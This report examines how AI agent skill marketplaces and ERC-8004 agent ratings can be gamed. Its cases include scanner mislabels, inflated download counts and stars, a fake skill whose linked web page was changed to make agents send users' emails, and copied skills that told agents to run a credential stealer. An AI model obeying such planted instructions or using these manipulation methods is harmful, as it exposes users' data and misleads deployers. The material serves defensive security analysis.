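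VirusTotal's verdict is consistent with all of this. By June, when the page gave a count, all 66 antivirus engines had passed the skill. The skill contained no malware, but it didn't match its record. PromptIntel could probably have fixed the mismatch by correcting a few fields, and a deployer could have checked the skill's key requirement in a minute. But the same "Suspicious" label could equally have meant that the skill stole keys.

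The overview on the June page for PromptIntel's skill described it as apparently legitimate but broader than its declaration. The page also listed five medium-severity findings from SkillSpector. One is that the skill contradicts its promise never to run without the user's awareness by allowing automatic updates every 48 hours once the user has agreed. Another describes what looks like an ordinary bug. The update is supposed to change only the list of threats in SHIELD.md, the local file of security rules, but it replaces everything below the list's heading. The next update will delete any rules a deployer has added at the bottom of the file, without warning.

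Someone who runs MoltThreats could lose their own security rules, which is more serious for them than a missing entry in ClawHub's record. Neither the reasons for April's "Suspicious" label nor the "Benign" verdict mentioned this risk. A deployer who blocked every suspicious skill would have gone without a legitimate feed, while one who trusted VirusTotal's verdict could have installed the skill and lost their rules. Either could have avoided the problem by reading the June findings and keeping their own rules in a separate file.

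### Looking at the project around a skill

Some flags look different when a reviewer considers the project a skill belongs to. Commands that restart a server may seem alarming in an isolated skill but ordinary in a collection of server tools. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each skill with its project's introduction and up to three other files, at a cost of about one cent per skill. After this check, only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

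The size of the drop depends partly on the definition used. A case stayed suspicious only if the skill fitted its project and the project itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill in an otherwise innocent project would not count, so 15 may be too low. Skills also often matched their projects only loosely. The subject fitted at least moderately in about 72% of cases, but the code was at least moderately similar in only 38.5%.

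Two researchers also inspected 18 randomly chosen repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. This is evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but the sample is small. Even if 15% of the repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would include no malicious ones about 5% of the time.

Holzbauer and colleagues had to leave ClawHub out of this check because it hosts skills itself, without a GitHub project to compare. The 0.52% can't be used to estimate how many of ClawHub's own warnings are wrong. ClawScan does consider some context, including publishers' notes explaining unusual behaviour. These notes are weaker evidence than a project with years of public history, because a publisher can write one in a few minutes to suit the skill.

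### When the reviewers can't agree either

Careful human reading does not always settle these disputes. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, two researchers with three and five years of experience in computer security independently read 359 flagged skills in full, 101 of them from ClawHub. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as dual-use (security tools usable for attack or defence) and 27 as false alarms. The remaining 121, about a third, stayed disputed.

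Precision is hard to calculate because so many cases are unresolved. The paper excludes the disputed skills. Leaving out the dual-use tools as well gives a precision of 131 / (131 + 27), or 83%, while counting them as malicious gives 211 / 238, or 89%. The table also shows precision if all of the disputed skills are counted as malicious or all as harmless.

| How to count the 80 dual-use skills | Disputed skills excluded | Disputed skills all malicious | Disputed skills all harmless |
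|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 83% | 90% | 47% |
| Malicious | 89% | 92% | 59% |
| Harmless | 55% | 70% | 36% |

Precision for the same 359 flags could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 92%. The extremes are unlikely, since the disputed skills are probably a mixture. If half of them were malicious and the dual-use tools were left out of the calculation, precision would be 69%. Leaving out the disputed skills is common, but it removes the hardest cases and so tends to overstate a detector's precision. A company that runs security tests might reasonably count dual-use tools as harmless, while a hospital might want to block them all.

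The same paper shows how much a scanner's settings matter. SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of ClawHub in Koc and colleagues' data, caught only 13 of 65 malicious skills in a smaller comparison. The researchers describe it as a keyword scanner, so they may have run it without its language model. A deployer who reads that SkillSpector passed a skill needs to know which settings the scan used.

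### How a publisher corrects a label

In February, a publisher who thought ClawHub had wrongly flagged a skill could email OpenClaw to ask for a review. By May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* described a command that owners could use to request a new scan. Some owners could also appeal from the skill's page, explaining what they had changed or why the flag was wrong.

By late November the procedure had changed again. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells publishers of a blocked version to download the scan results, fix the problem, and upload the skill under a new version number. People who can't sign in because of a ban or a disabled account can use an appeal form. Moderators can still lift a hold once they confirm a false positive, and a staff guide on Tessl includes a command for rescanning a skill. Access to the scan results is an improvement because publishers no longer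 have to guess what went wrong, but the advice to fix the skill doesn't help someone whose skill had no fault.

The November rules also let ClawHub act against accounts automatically. It checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and warns those above a threshold. If a publisher is still above it at the next scan after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may ban the account without further review. ClawHub keeps less certain signals out of this process, but an honest publisher who misses the warning could still lose the account before a person has examined the case.

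Publishers may respond to a warning label by removing code from a skill. In one complaint, *False positive*, iret77 asked ClawHub to clear a "suspicious" flag from clawsy, a skill that connects OpenClaw to a companion app for the Mac. An earlier version had included scripts that changed OpenClaw's settings and restarted part of it. iret77 said the scripts were legitimate but "indistinguishable from malicious behavior by automated scanning", and had therefore removed all code from the package, leaving two text documents. iret77 had already made a similar request for the previous version.

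Users now download the scripts from GitHub when they install the skill, so ClawHub no longer has a copy to scan, and iret77 can change them without publishing a new version. This also resembles "Yahoo Finance", whose instructions sent users elsewhere for a program to run. Nothing suggests that iret77 meant harm, and the request disclosed where the code had gone. But users would have been safer if the scripts had stayed in the package with an explanation, and the warning label gave iret77 a reason to remove them.

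## A fake skill and its install count: how popularity is manufactured

Marketplaces usually show a skill's download, install or star count next to its security label. A deployer may take a high count to mean that thousands of others have tried the skill and found nothing wrong. In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported that it had published a fake skill, made it look popular by borrowing other people's popularity, and reached about 26,000 agents.

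### Borrowed stars and a paid advertisement

The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a tool for building a brand's web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that AIR's researchers said they needed less than an hour to prepare the experiment. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, and it was accepted after a few days. The collection had around 36,000 stars, which any GitHub user can give a project to show approval. The skill then inherited those stars, although people had given them before the skill was added (The Hacker News, 2026).

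AIR also got a clean scan from every scanner it tried. Readers can check one of these results without relying on AIR. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit page on the marketplace skills.sh, shows that the skill passed and was rated safe on May 2, seven weeks before AIR's report. Finally, AIR ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed a web page that the skill directed agents to consult. Agents that followed the new instructions sent AIR their user's email address, and AIR used these messages to count the agents. This is better evidence of reach than a download count, because each message came from an agent that had acted on AIR's instructions. The count could still overstate the number of people if some ran the skill on several machines, and it leaves out agents that had the skill but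 never used it after the change.

The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills when it published the number. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, repeats the number in its announcement *Partnering with Air* but adds no second measurement. AIR also said it could have taken full control of every agent it reached. Nobody has confirmed that either, and the damage would have depended on each agent's permissions.

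Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that the stars persuaded anyone. The advertisement may have brought in most of the users, and a marketer who tapped it might never have seen the GitHub page. AIR could have separated the two effects by advertising two copies of the skill, one in the popular collection and one in an empty project. The experiment is good evidence that a popular collection can pass on its reputation to a bad skill, but weak evidence of how many users that reputation attracts.

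Hoppe found the skill's file still in the GitHub collection on September 23, three months after AIR publicly explained what the skill was.

### How a false count becomes a real one

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, had already tested the effect of a false number more directly in early 2026. OpenClaw had just changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot, and its marketplace was called ClawdHub. According to 404 Media, O'Reilly published a skill there called "What Would Elon Do" that contained a harmless backdoor.

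O'Reilly told The Stack that he raised the skill's download count to over 4,000 by sending the same request in a loop. The marketplace didn't limit the number of requests or check whether they all came from one person. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and within eight hours 16 developers in seven countries had installed and run it. O'Reilly then ended the experiment.

The marketplace counts download requests, which anyone can send, and ranks skills by that count. An attacker only has to send enough false requests to move a skill to where people look first. Some of those people then install it, and their real downloads help keep it there after the attacker stops.

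By March, ClawHub had closed O'Reilly's route, or at least added checks to ordinary downloads. It limited how fast anyone could send requests and ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user or internet address within an hour. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a second route through the function that increased the count, which was open to the public, apparently by mistake, and had none of these checks.

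Silverfort, a security company, published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 downloads of it. Within minutes the skill was at the top of its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities.

Silverfort's published figure of 3,900 counts runs, not distinct users, although the company could have counted users because its skill sent back user names. A skill that checked email every hour would run 144 times in six days, so 27 users could produce about 3,900 runs. The real number of users was probably higher, given the spread of cities.

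Silverfort told OpenClaw about the flaw on March 16, and OpenClaw fixed it in less than 24 hours. The fix slows cheating but doesn't end it. If ClawHub counts one download per address per hour, a single address can still add 24 a day, and someone with 100 addresses could match O'Reilly's 4,000 in less than two days, unless ClawHub has other checks. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research by Orca Security, which found that people could also inflate install counts in another marketplace, for coding-agent skills, without logging in.

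### A malicious skill with 1.7 million installs

An attacker can also collect installs with a harmless skill and change it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a real campaign from July 2026. Someone using the name karli-paperclip copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills were on skills.sh by July 5. They were identical to the originals at that point, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

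On July 11 the attacker added set-up instructions that told agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys. That day the leading skill was eighth on the marketplace's trending list, and six of the skills together showed 46,600 installs. By August 2 the whole family showed over 1.7 million. Zenity reported the campaign, and GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours.

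Nobody knows how many victims there were. The counters don't show unique users, and because many of the skills refer to one another, one person may have installed several. The count of 46,600 is also surprisingly high for a nine-day-old copy of someone else's project. The attacker may have inflated it, although Zenity doesn't claim this.

The same attacker put two packages containing the key-stealing program on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. On skills.sh, the altered skills stayed up for three weeks while their install counts kept rising. The PyPI packages had fewer users than the skills but were caught sooner because specialists were looking. Popularity is good evidence of safety only if users notice harm and complain, and they have very little to notice when a program copies an access key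 and then deletes itself.

### The price of a star

GitHub stars are sold at published prices. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers who charged $0.10 to $2.00 a star in July 2024. Most had a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars and promised delivery within days or hours. AIR got the benefit of 36,000 stars by having one submission accepted. Buying that many at those prices would cost between $3,600 and $72,000.

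The researchers searched the public record of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days. A seller's accounts tend to show the second pattern because the seller has promised quick delivery.

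This search produced 6.0 million suspected fake stars. He and colleagues then identified 18,617 projects that seemed to have benefited from a campaign. Each project had at least one month in which it received more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of its new stars. Fake stars also made up more than 10% of each project's total.

Buyers of fake stars concentrate them on projects they want people to see. Fake stars were never more than about 1% of all the stars given in a month, but in July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected fake-star campaign behind them. A deployer who looks only at fast-rising projects is therefore looking where fake stars are most common.

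Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The names of the deleted projects mostly suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats. Because the deleted files were unavailable, He and colleagues inferred the malware from the names and from similar projects still online. Many of the surviving projects they examined were spam or phishing. AI projects, including academic papers and start-ups' products, were the next largest group.

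He and colleagues also estimated how many real stars followed an increase in real or fake ones.

| When | Change in real stars after 1% more real stars | Change in real stars after 1% more fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| Month after that | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

Fake stars thus had about a fifth of the effect of real ones for two months, then a slightly negative effect. These are correlations, and a project whose owner buys stars may do badly for other reasons. He et al. conclude that buying stars is a poor way to build a following, which is probably right for a start-up. The finding is less reassuring about malware, because 84% of the suspected projects were active for less than ten days, far less than the two months of extra attention.

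A site's ranking method can limit how much fake popularity helps a project. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page. The archive covers just five programming languages, so the true number is higher, but GitHub's ranking seems to keep out most projects with bought stars. By contrast, when Silverfort tested ClawHub's search, a rise in a skill's download count was enough to move it up the results.

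A project accused of buying stars may be innocent. Hao He and colleagues note that even if their method were 99% accurate, about 180 of the projects on their list would be innocent, and they avoided naming projects that weren't obviously malicious. A rival could also buy the stars, although the researchers assume that whoever gained from them probably arranged them. If a project has 300 stars and gains 20 a month, a rival could buy it 100 more for as little as $10. Fake stars would then make up 83% of the stars it gained that month and 24% of its overall total, enough to meet the researchers' criteria. The security company Socket already uses the method to warn its customers about software they depend on, so a false accusation could drive users away from a project. Such a warning is a reason to inspect the project, but it doesn't show who paid for the stars.

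### Whether agents follow the numbers

Many agents can search for skills and install them without a person choosing them. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars, the agent picked Silverfort's fake one and gave its score, the highest, as the reason.

The agent chose from search results that gave each skill's name, summary and score. ClawHub calculated the score from both how well the skill's text matched the request and how many downloads the skill had. The false download count therefore influenced the agent through the score, even though the agent never saw the count itself. Telling an agent to ignore popularity wouldn't help if popularity is part of the score it uses to judge relevance.

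This single demonstration doesn't show how strong the effect is. If the search had returned five suitable skills and the agent had chosen at random, it would still have picked the fake one 20% of the time. A proper test would repeat the search many times, setting the fake skill's count high in half the runs and low in the other half. It would need about 290 runs in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in how often the agent chose the fake skill.

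*AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the security company Island tested agents on malicious projects already on GitHub. Island had found about 7,600 such projects, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. When it asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free server that would connect an agent to Walmart, both recommended the same malicious project as their first choice.

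Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did somewhat better when Island asked it for a free skill for writing "cinematic" prompts. In one run it recommended a legitimate project but also gave the malicious project's installation steps, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs it looked at the malicious project more closely and refused to recommend it. Because the results varied between runs, a single good or bad answer is weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

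Island's tests show that agents can find and recommend malware without anyone sending them a link. The tests don't isolate the effect of popularity, since the malicious projects also had convincing descriptions and copied the names of real projects. One had only 63 stars, while the project it imitated had over 67,000, so a large star count can't have been the main thing that attracted agents to it.

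Agents could make false popularity spread faster than people do if they consistently choose the skill with the highest score, because each choice would add a download and raise the score the next agent sees. People's choices vary more because their tastes differ and some look beyond the top results.

### What a count can still tell a deployer

A low count is more trustworthy than a high one because publishers have little reason to hide downloads. A skill with eight installs probably has few users on that marketplace, so a deployer shouldn't expect others to have found its faults. A skill with 4,000 downloads may have thousands of users, or one user running a script that downloads it repeatedly. Even without cheating, downloads can far outnumber installs, as they did for the MoltThreats skill.

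Skills with high download counts can be safer or more dangerous than average, depending on how many malicious skills have faked counts, and a deployer can't tell which from the count alone. Take the earlier marketplace of 30,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and suppose that 5% of the harmless skills, or 1,495, have more than 4,000 downloads. If only one malicious skill passes 4,000, the chance that a popular skill is malicious is 1 in 1,496, much lower than the marketplace average of 1 in 300. If attackers inflate the counts of 50 malicious skills past 4,000, the chance is 1 in 31, about ten times the average.

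Signs of use are harder to fake than stars. He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or wrote comments. They also found 738 published software packages linked to the suspected projects. For 70% of these, no other package in the same registry depended on them. Language models have since made plausible comments and bug reports easy to produce, so dependence by other known projects is probably a better sign of use than either.

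Checking the publisher would have exposed the Paperclip copies, which came from an organisation called getpaperclipai when the real one is paperclipai. Another account, found by Island, differed from a well-known developer's name by a single character. It is safest to follow the link from the project's own website, because a search can lead to the imitation. Checking only who owned the collection wouldn't have caught AIR's skill, because those owners were genuine. The false name was in an address inside the skill, stitch-design.ai, while Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. A deployer therefore has to check who controls each address a skill sends the agent to, as well as who published the skill.

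Pinning a version means keeping the exact copy that someone reviewed and refusing updates until they have been reviewed too. A deployer who had pinned the Paperclip skills on July 5 would not have received the instructions added on July 11. Pinning doesn't protect against a skill that is harmful from the start, like Silverfort's, and it wouldn't have stopped AIR, which changed a web page rather than the skill. Pinning also delays security fixes. Orca's research found that some marketplaces don't offer it, so deployers may have to store their own copies.

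Waiting before installing anything new gives other people time to find problems. With the Paperclip copies, a two-week wait from their first appearance would have ended on July 19, when they were malicious and still trending. A 30-day wait would have ended on August 4, two days after their removal. Longer waits can still miss malware, since one project in He and colleagues' data added its malware link six months after it was created. Waiting also helps only if someone examines the skill in the meantime. Zenity found the Paperclip campaign by running a large batch of skills in a controlled setting and recording what they did. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale, using fake access keys, before giving a skill real ones.

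## ERC-8004: agent ratings on a public blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for giving AI agents public ratings that no single company controls. A deployer can use these ratings when its agent needs to hire an unfamiliar agent, a case where download counts don't help. The ratings are kept on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers. Anyone can add an entry for a fee, and nobody can delete one. People and agents make entries from wallets, accounts controlled by whoever holds a secret key. A wallet is free to create and doesn't require a name.

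*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was first published as a draft in August 2025 and went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on January 29, 2026. Its identity registry lists agents, each with a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. Its Reputation Registry holds the agents' ratings. The designers also planned a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else rerun the job.

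An agent's owner can sell its identity or change its description file. The ratings stay with the agent's number in both cases, so a buyer could put different software behind a well-rated agent.

### What a rating contains

QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page on a site for browsing the registries, shows a rating of 100 that agent 6888 received on January 30, 2026, with the tags "All-in-one" and "user". The attached comment says that the project lacks a clear strategy for standing out from competitors and hasn't disclosed its team or plans. A program that reads only the number would record a perfect score. QuickNode also shows a rating of 80 that another agent received that day, with a comment praising how "they've standardized agent interactions", which sounds like praise for ERC-8004 itself. Neither comment describes a job that the rated agent did.

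Anyone with a wallet can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and any operator the owner has approved (QuickNode, 2026). But the registry blocks them only by wallet address, so an owner can send a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there.

Only the wallet that submitted a rating can revoke it. Anyone, including the agent's owner, can attach a response to a false complaint, but the response doesn't change the average. The owner can also register the agent again under a new number, but loses the good ratings along with the bad. Cheats can do the same, so ERC-8004 has the problem with cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities on different blockchains, would keep penalties in place even after the owner removed a link. Presumably an owner could still start again with an identity that was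 never linked.

### Why the designers left the scoring to others

The designers wanted agents from different organisations to find and assess one another without an intermediary who could censor the record. They also expected some tasks to need more assurance than others. Client ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis. The registry therefore publishes raw ratings, which the designers hoped scoring services, auditors and insurers would build on.

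ERC-8004's main weakness is that one party can pose as many to inflate the reputation of fake agents. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site warns of these Sybil attacks. According to the draft, the standard's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, and others will work out which reviewers to trust.

The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings, and the caller has to list which reviewers to count. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a programming library, says the list must not be empty, to guard against Sybil attacks. But a caller who doesn't know whom to trust can fetch the list of everyone who has rated the agent and submit all of it, which gives the unfiltered average.

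The later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued that authorisation discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. Authorisation would have kept strangers from posting false complaints, but it would not have prevented false praise, because a dishonest owner can authorise their own wallets. The contracts now in use (the programs that run the registries) have neither safeguard.

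The open record does have one clear advantage over MoltThreats or a marketplace's download counter, which is that outsiders can examine every entry.

### Four requirements for a trustworthy average

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026. BNB Smart Chain and Base are blockchains that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum for much lower fees. The data cover 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

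Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum up to June 9, found that about 95% of agents had no client on record. Of the 1,652 that had any, 1,473 had exactly one, so the "average" rating of most rated agents on Ethereum comes from a single wallet.

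The ERC-8004 ratings met none of the four requirements that Xiong and colleagues set for an average a deployer could trust when someone has a reason to cheat. Those requirements are that the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale, that a few false ratings cannot move the average far, that each rating reflects a real dealing with the agent, and that manipulation costs more than it gains.

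The values aren't comparable because the standard allows a rating to record almost anything. Examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include an uptime of 99.77% and a response time of 560 milliseconds. An agent with one rating of each kind would have an average of about 330, which would rise if the agent became slower. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue.

Counting only ratings with the same tag helps less than it should, because people use tags differently. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of about 37, evidently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 could therefore be a good rating or a very bad one.

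Some services built on the registry deal with this. QuickNode computes its own score from an approved list of tags and counts only values from 0 to 100 (QuickNode, 2026). But HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a format for collecting agents' reputations, stores only the average and the number of ratings, so a service that relies on those two numbers cannot detect a distorted average.

### Moving an average with one rating

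If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of x changes the mean to (nm + x)/(n + 1). To reach any target t, an attacker therefore submits

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean down to 0 with a single rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 = −155,044.8, which the registry accepts because its limit is 10³⁸ in either direction. If the agent had a million honest ratings, the attacker would only need to enter a bigger number, at no extra cost. A single rating can also inflate a mean. For an agent with ten ratings averaging 40, a rating of 645 raises the average to 95.

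The agent's owner could best undo the damage with the same trick, using a friend's wallet to submit a rating of 155,244.6 and bring the average back to 99.9.

The obvious fix is to limit values to between 0 and 100. An attacker then needs several false ratings to shift the mean. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, raising the mean to t takes at least n(t − m)/(100 − t) ratings of 100, and lowering it to t takes at least n(m − t)/t ratings of 0.

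A deployer might hire only agents whose ratings average at least 90 out of 100. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 would need 50 false perfect scores to qualify, but six false zeros would disqualify an agent with 100 ratings averaging 95. Sabotage takes far fewer ratings than false praise when the threshold is high, because a zero is 90 points below the threshold and a perfect score is only 10 points above it.

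Most real agents' scores are much easier to change than these two. Xiong and colleagues looked at tags that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100 and found that, even with capped values, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. This is largely because rated agents had few ratings, with an average of 2.0 each on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. With so few ratings, one honest rating would also change an agent's score a lot, so the scores would be unreliable even if nobody cheated.

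The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is much harder to manipulate. One absurd value hardly changes it, and an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control it. The table shows how many false ratings it takes to push each of two agents below 90, and what they cost at Base's median fee of $0.0027 per rating.

| How the ratings are combined | Agent with 4 ratings averaging 95 | Agent with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9 |
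|---|---|---|
| Mean, any value allowed | 1 ($0.003) | 1 ($0.003) |
| Mean, values from 0 to 100 | 1 ($0.003) | 171 ($0.46) |
| Median, values from 0 to 100 | at most 4 ($0.011) | about 1,550 ($4.19) |

Scoring agents by their median rating makes the attack on the most-rated agent about 1,550 times as expensive, but the attack still costs only about $4. The median also hides rare harm, since an agent that robs one client in ten can have the same median as one that robs none. A deployer would also want to see the number of very low ratings.

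### What manipulation costs and what it might earn

The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating is usually enough to move an agent across the threshold of 90, so these are also the median costs of doing so.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of manipulating an agent's score with the payments that Base agents had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median was 259 times the cost of manipulation.

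Manipulation may be unprofitable despite that ratio, because the attacker gains only the extra income a false rating brings, not the agent's whole income. An owner who buys one false rating for an agent that would otherwise earn $0.70 breaks even if the rating raises those earnings by about 0.4%. Nobody has measured whether better scores bring in more work, so even this seemingly small increase is uncertain. The possible profit is also tiny for most agents, so an attacker would need to automate the manipulation across many of them. The payment figures leave out money that went to shared wallets or through an escrow account, so some agents earned more than the data show.

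### Whether the reviewers had dealt with the agents

A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but the registry doesn't require or check either. Almost all ratings had neither: 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BNB Smart Chain.

Some of these reviewers may have used the agent and skipped an optional field. To test this, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent USDC, a digital dollar, using the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check counted payments to anyone, so it could include reviewers who never paid the agent they rated. But it missed reviewers who paid in some other way or used a free service, so it doesn't prove that the other 94.9% of ratings were invented.

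The list of rated agents gives more reason to suspect fake reviews. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no description file when the study ended, so their entries gave clients no way to contact them. Clients may have found a few of these agents elsewhere, but it is hard to see what most of their reviewers could have been rating.

### Reviewers whose money came from the same place

A new wallet needs money for the fee before it can submit a rating, and the blockchain publicly records the first payment into it. Xiong and colleagues identified the first funder of each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, directly or through another reviewer. They treated reviewers in these groups as probable Sybils.

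| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that also had others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

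The last row is the displayed score minus the score without the flagged ratings, so flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BNB Smart Chain. The paper's reference to inflation "after removal" could suggest the opposite, but by its formula, removing the flagged ratings lowers the median Ethereum score in this group by 11 points. For Ethereum agents with a valid file and a listed service, the ones a deployer might hire, the median drop was 15.9 points.

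The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain could be a side effect of automatic ratings rather than sabotage. Twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings there, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. Automatic 70s will lower the score of any agent whose other ratings are higher. The averages also seem to mix tags with different scales, so the score changes are only rough measures.

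### Why strangers can share a funder

The funding test can also flag unrelated people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and exchanges commonly send withdrawals from a few large wallets. Two strangers who use the same exchange can therefore have the same first funder.

Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were programs on the blockchain, since many unrelated people may use the same program. But exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, and the paper and its appendices describe no step to remove those. The paper also gives no minimum size for a group. If two reviewers are enough, honest people run a high risk of being grouped with strangers. Suppose an exchange's wallet was the first funder of 1% of Ethereum reviewers, all honest and unconnected. Each of those reviewers would have a 1 − 0.99⁶¹⁷, or 99.8%, chance of sharing that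 funder with at least one of the 617 other reviewers.

Companies that set up wallets for their customers could cause the same problem. The study found that one platform's account had registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 to separate addresses. If a platform like this also pays its customers' first fees, they will all look like one person.

Another reason for doubt comes from the 770 ratings on Base that included proof of payment. The funding test flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means nothing because reviewers can enter whatever they like. But they report in an appendix that 668 of the proofs point to real transfers into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. The study doesn't establish whether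 the reviewers were genuine customers with a common funder, were one operator hiring its own agents, or copied the payment references from the public record.

The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination, and the appendices describe one group on each blockchain. The 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours, which unconnected exchange customers would be unlikely to do. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. On Ethereum, nine wallets gave three agents a total of 90 ratings, nearly all with a score of 100.

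The BNB Smart Chain group wrote 74% of the ratings on that blockchain, so the finding that most ratings there are coordinated is solid. The Ethereum and Base groups wrote only 3% and 0.7% of the ratings on their blockchains. Xiong and colleagues say that other large groups also reused the same scores and tags, but they don't check the method against reviewers known to be independent. The figures of 73.5% and 90.6% therefore depend mostly on the funding link and may be too high.

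The test also misses some coordinated reviewers. The 80 wallets on Base got their money through a program, and because the test excludes such funders, it would have missed them. The researchers found them only by tracing who had operated the program. An attacker could also evade the test by withdrawing money from several exchanges to separate wallets.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove dishonesty. A monitoring company might use 20 wallets to report agents' uptime accurately, though the reports would still come from one source, not 20.

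*ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet*, a less reliable account, describes similar behaviour on another blockchain. It reports three agents with 431, 936 and 437 suspicious reviewers, whose wallets had each made exactly two transactions, one to receive money and one to submit a rating. For one agent, the registry returned an average of 98, which the account recalculates as 35. The developer who wrote it was presenting a rival scoring tool that ignores wallets with fewer than five transactions. That rule excludes honest newcomers, and an attacker can satisfy it with three more cheap transactions per wallet.

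### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to both registries. They want the identity registry to have a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. For ratings, they recommend a public list that gives each tag a unit and a permitted range, and a default score based on a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. They would also limit how much one reviewer can contribute, since one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop the attack that uses a single huge number and make scores easier to compare, but they would do little against someone with hundreds of wallets.

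The researchers therefore propose limiting each funder's influence instead of each wallet's, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. This would make cheating more expensive, but it would still have the problem with exchanges. If 300 honest reviewers withdrew their money from the same exchange, they might together count for no more than one person. If the registry exempted exchanges, attackers could fund their wallets through them. The exemption may still be the better choice, because attackers would have to pay a withdrawal fee for each wallet and the exchange might know who they were.

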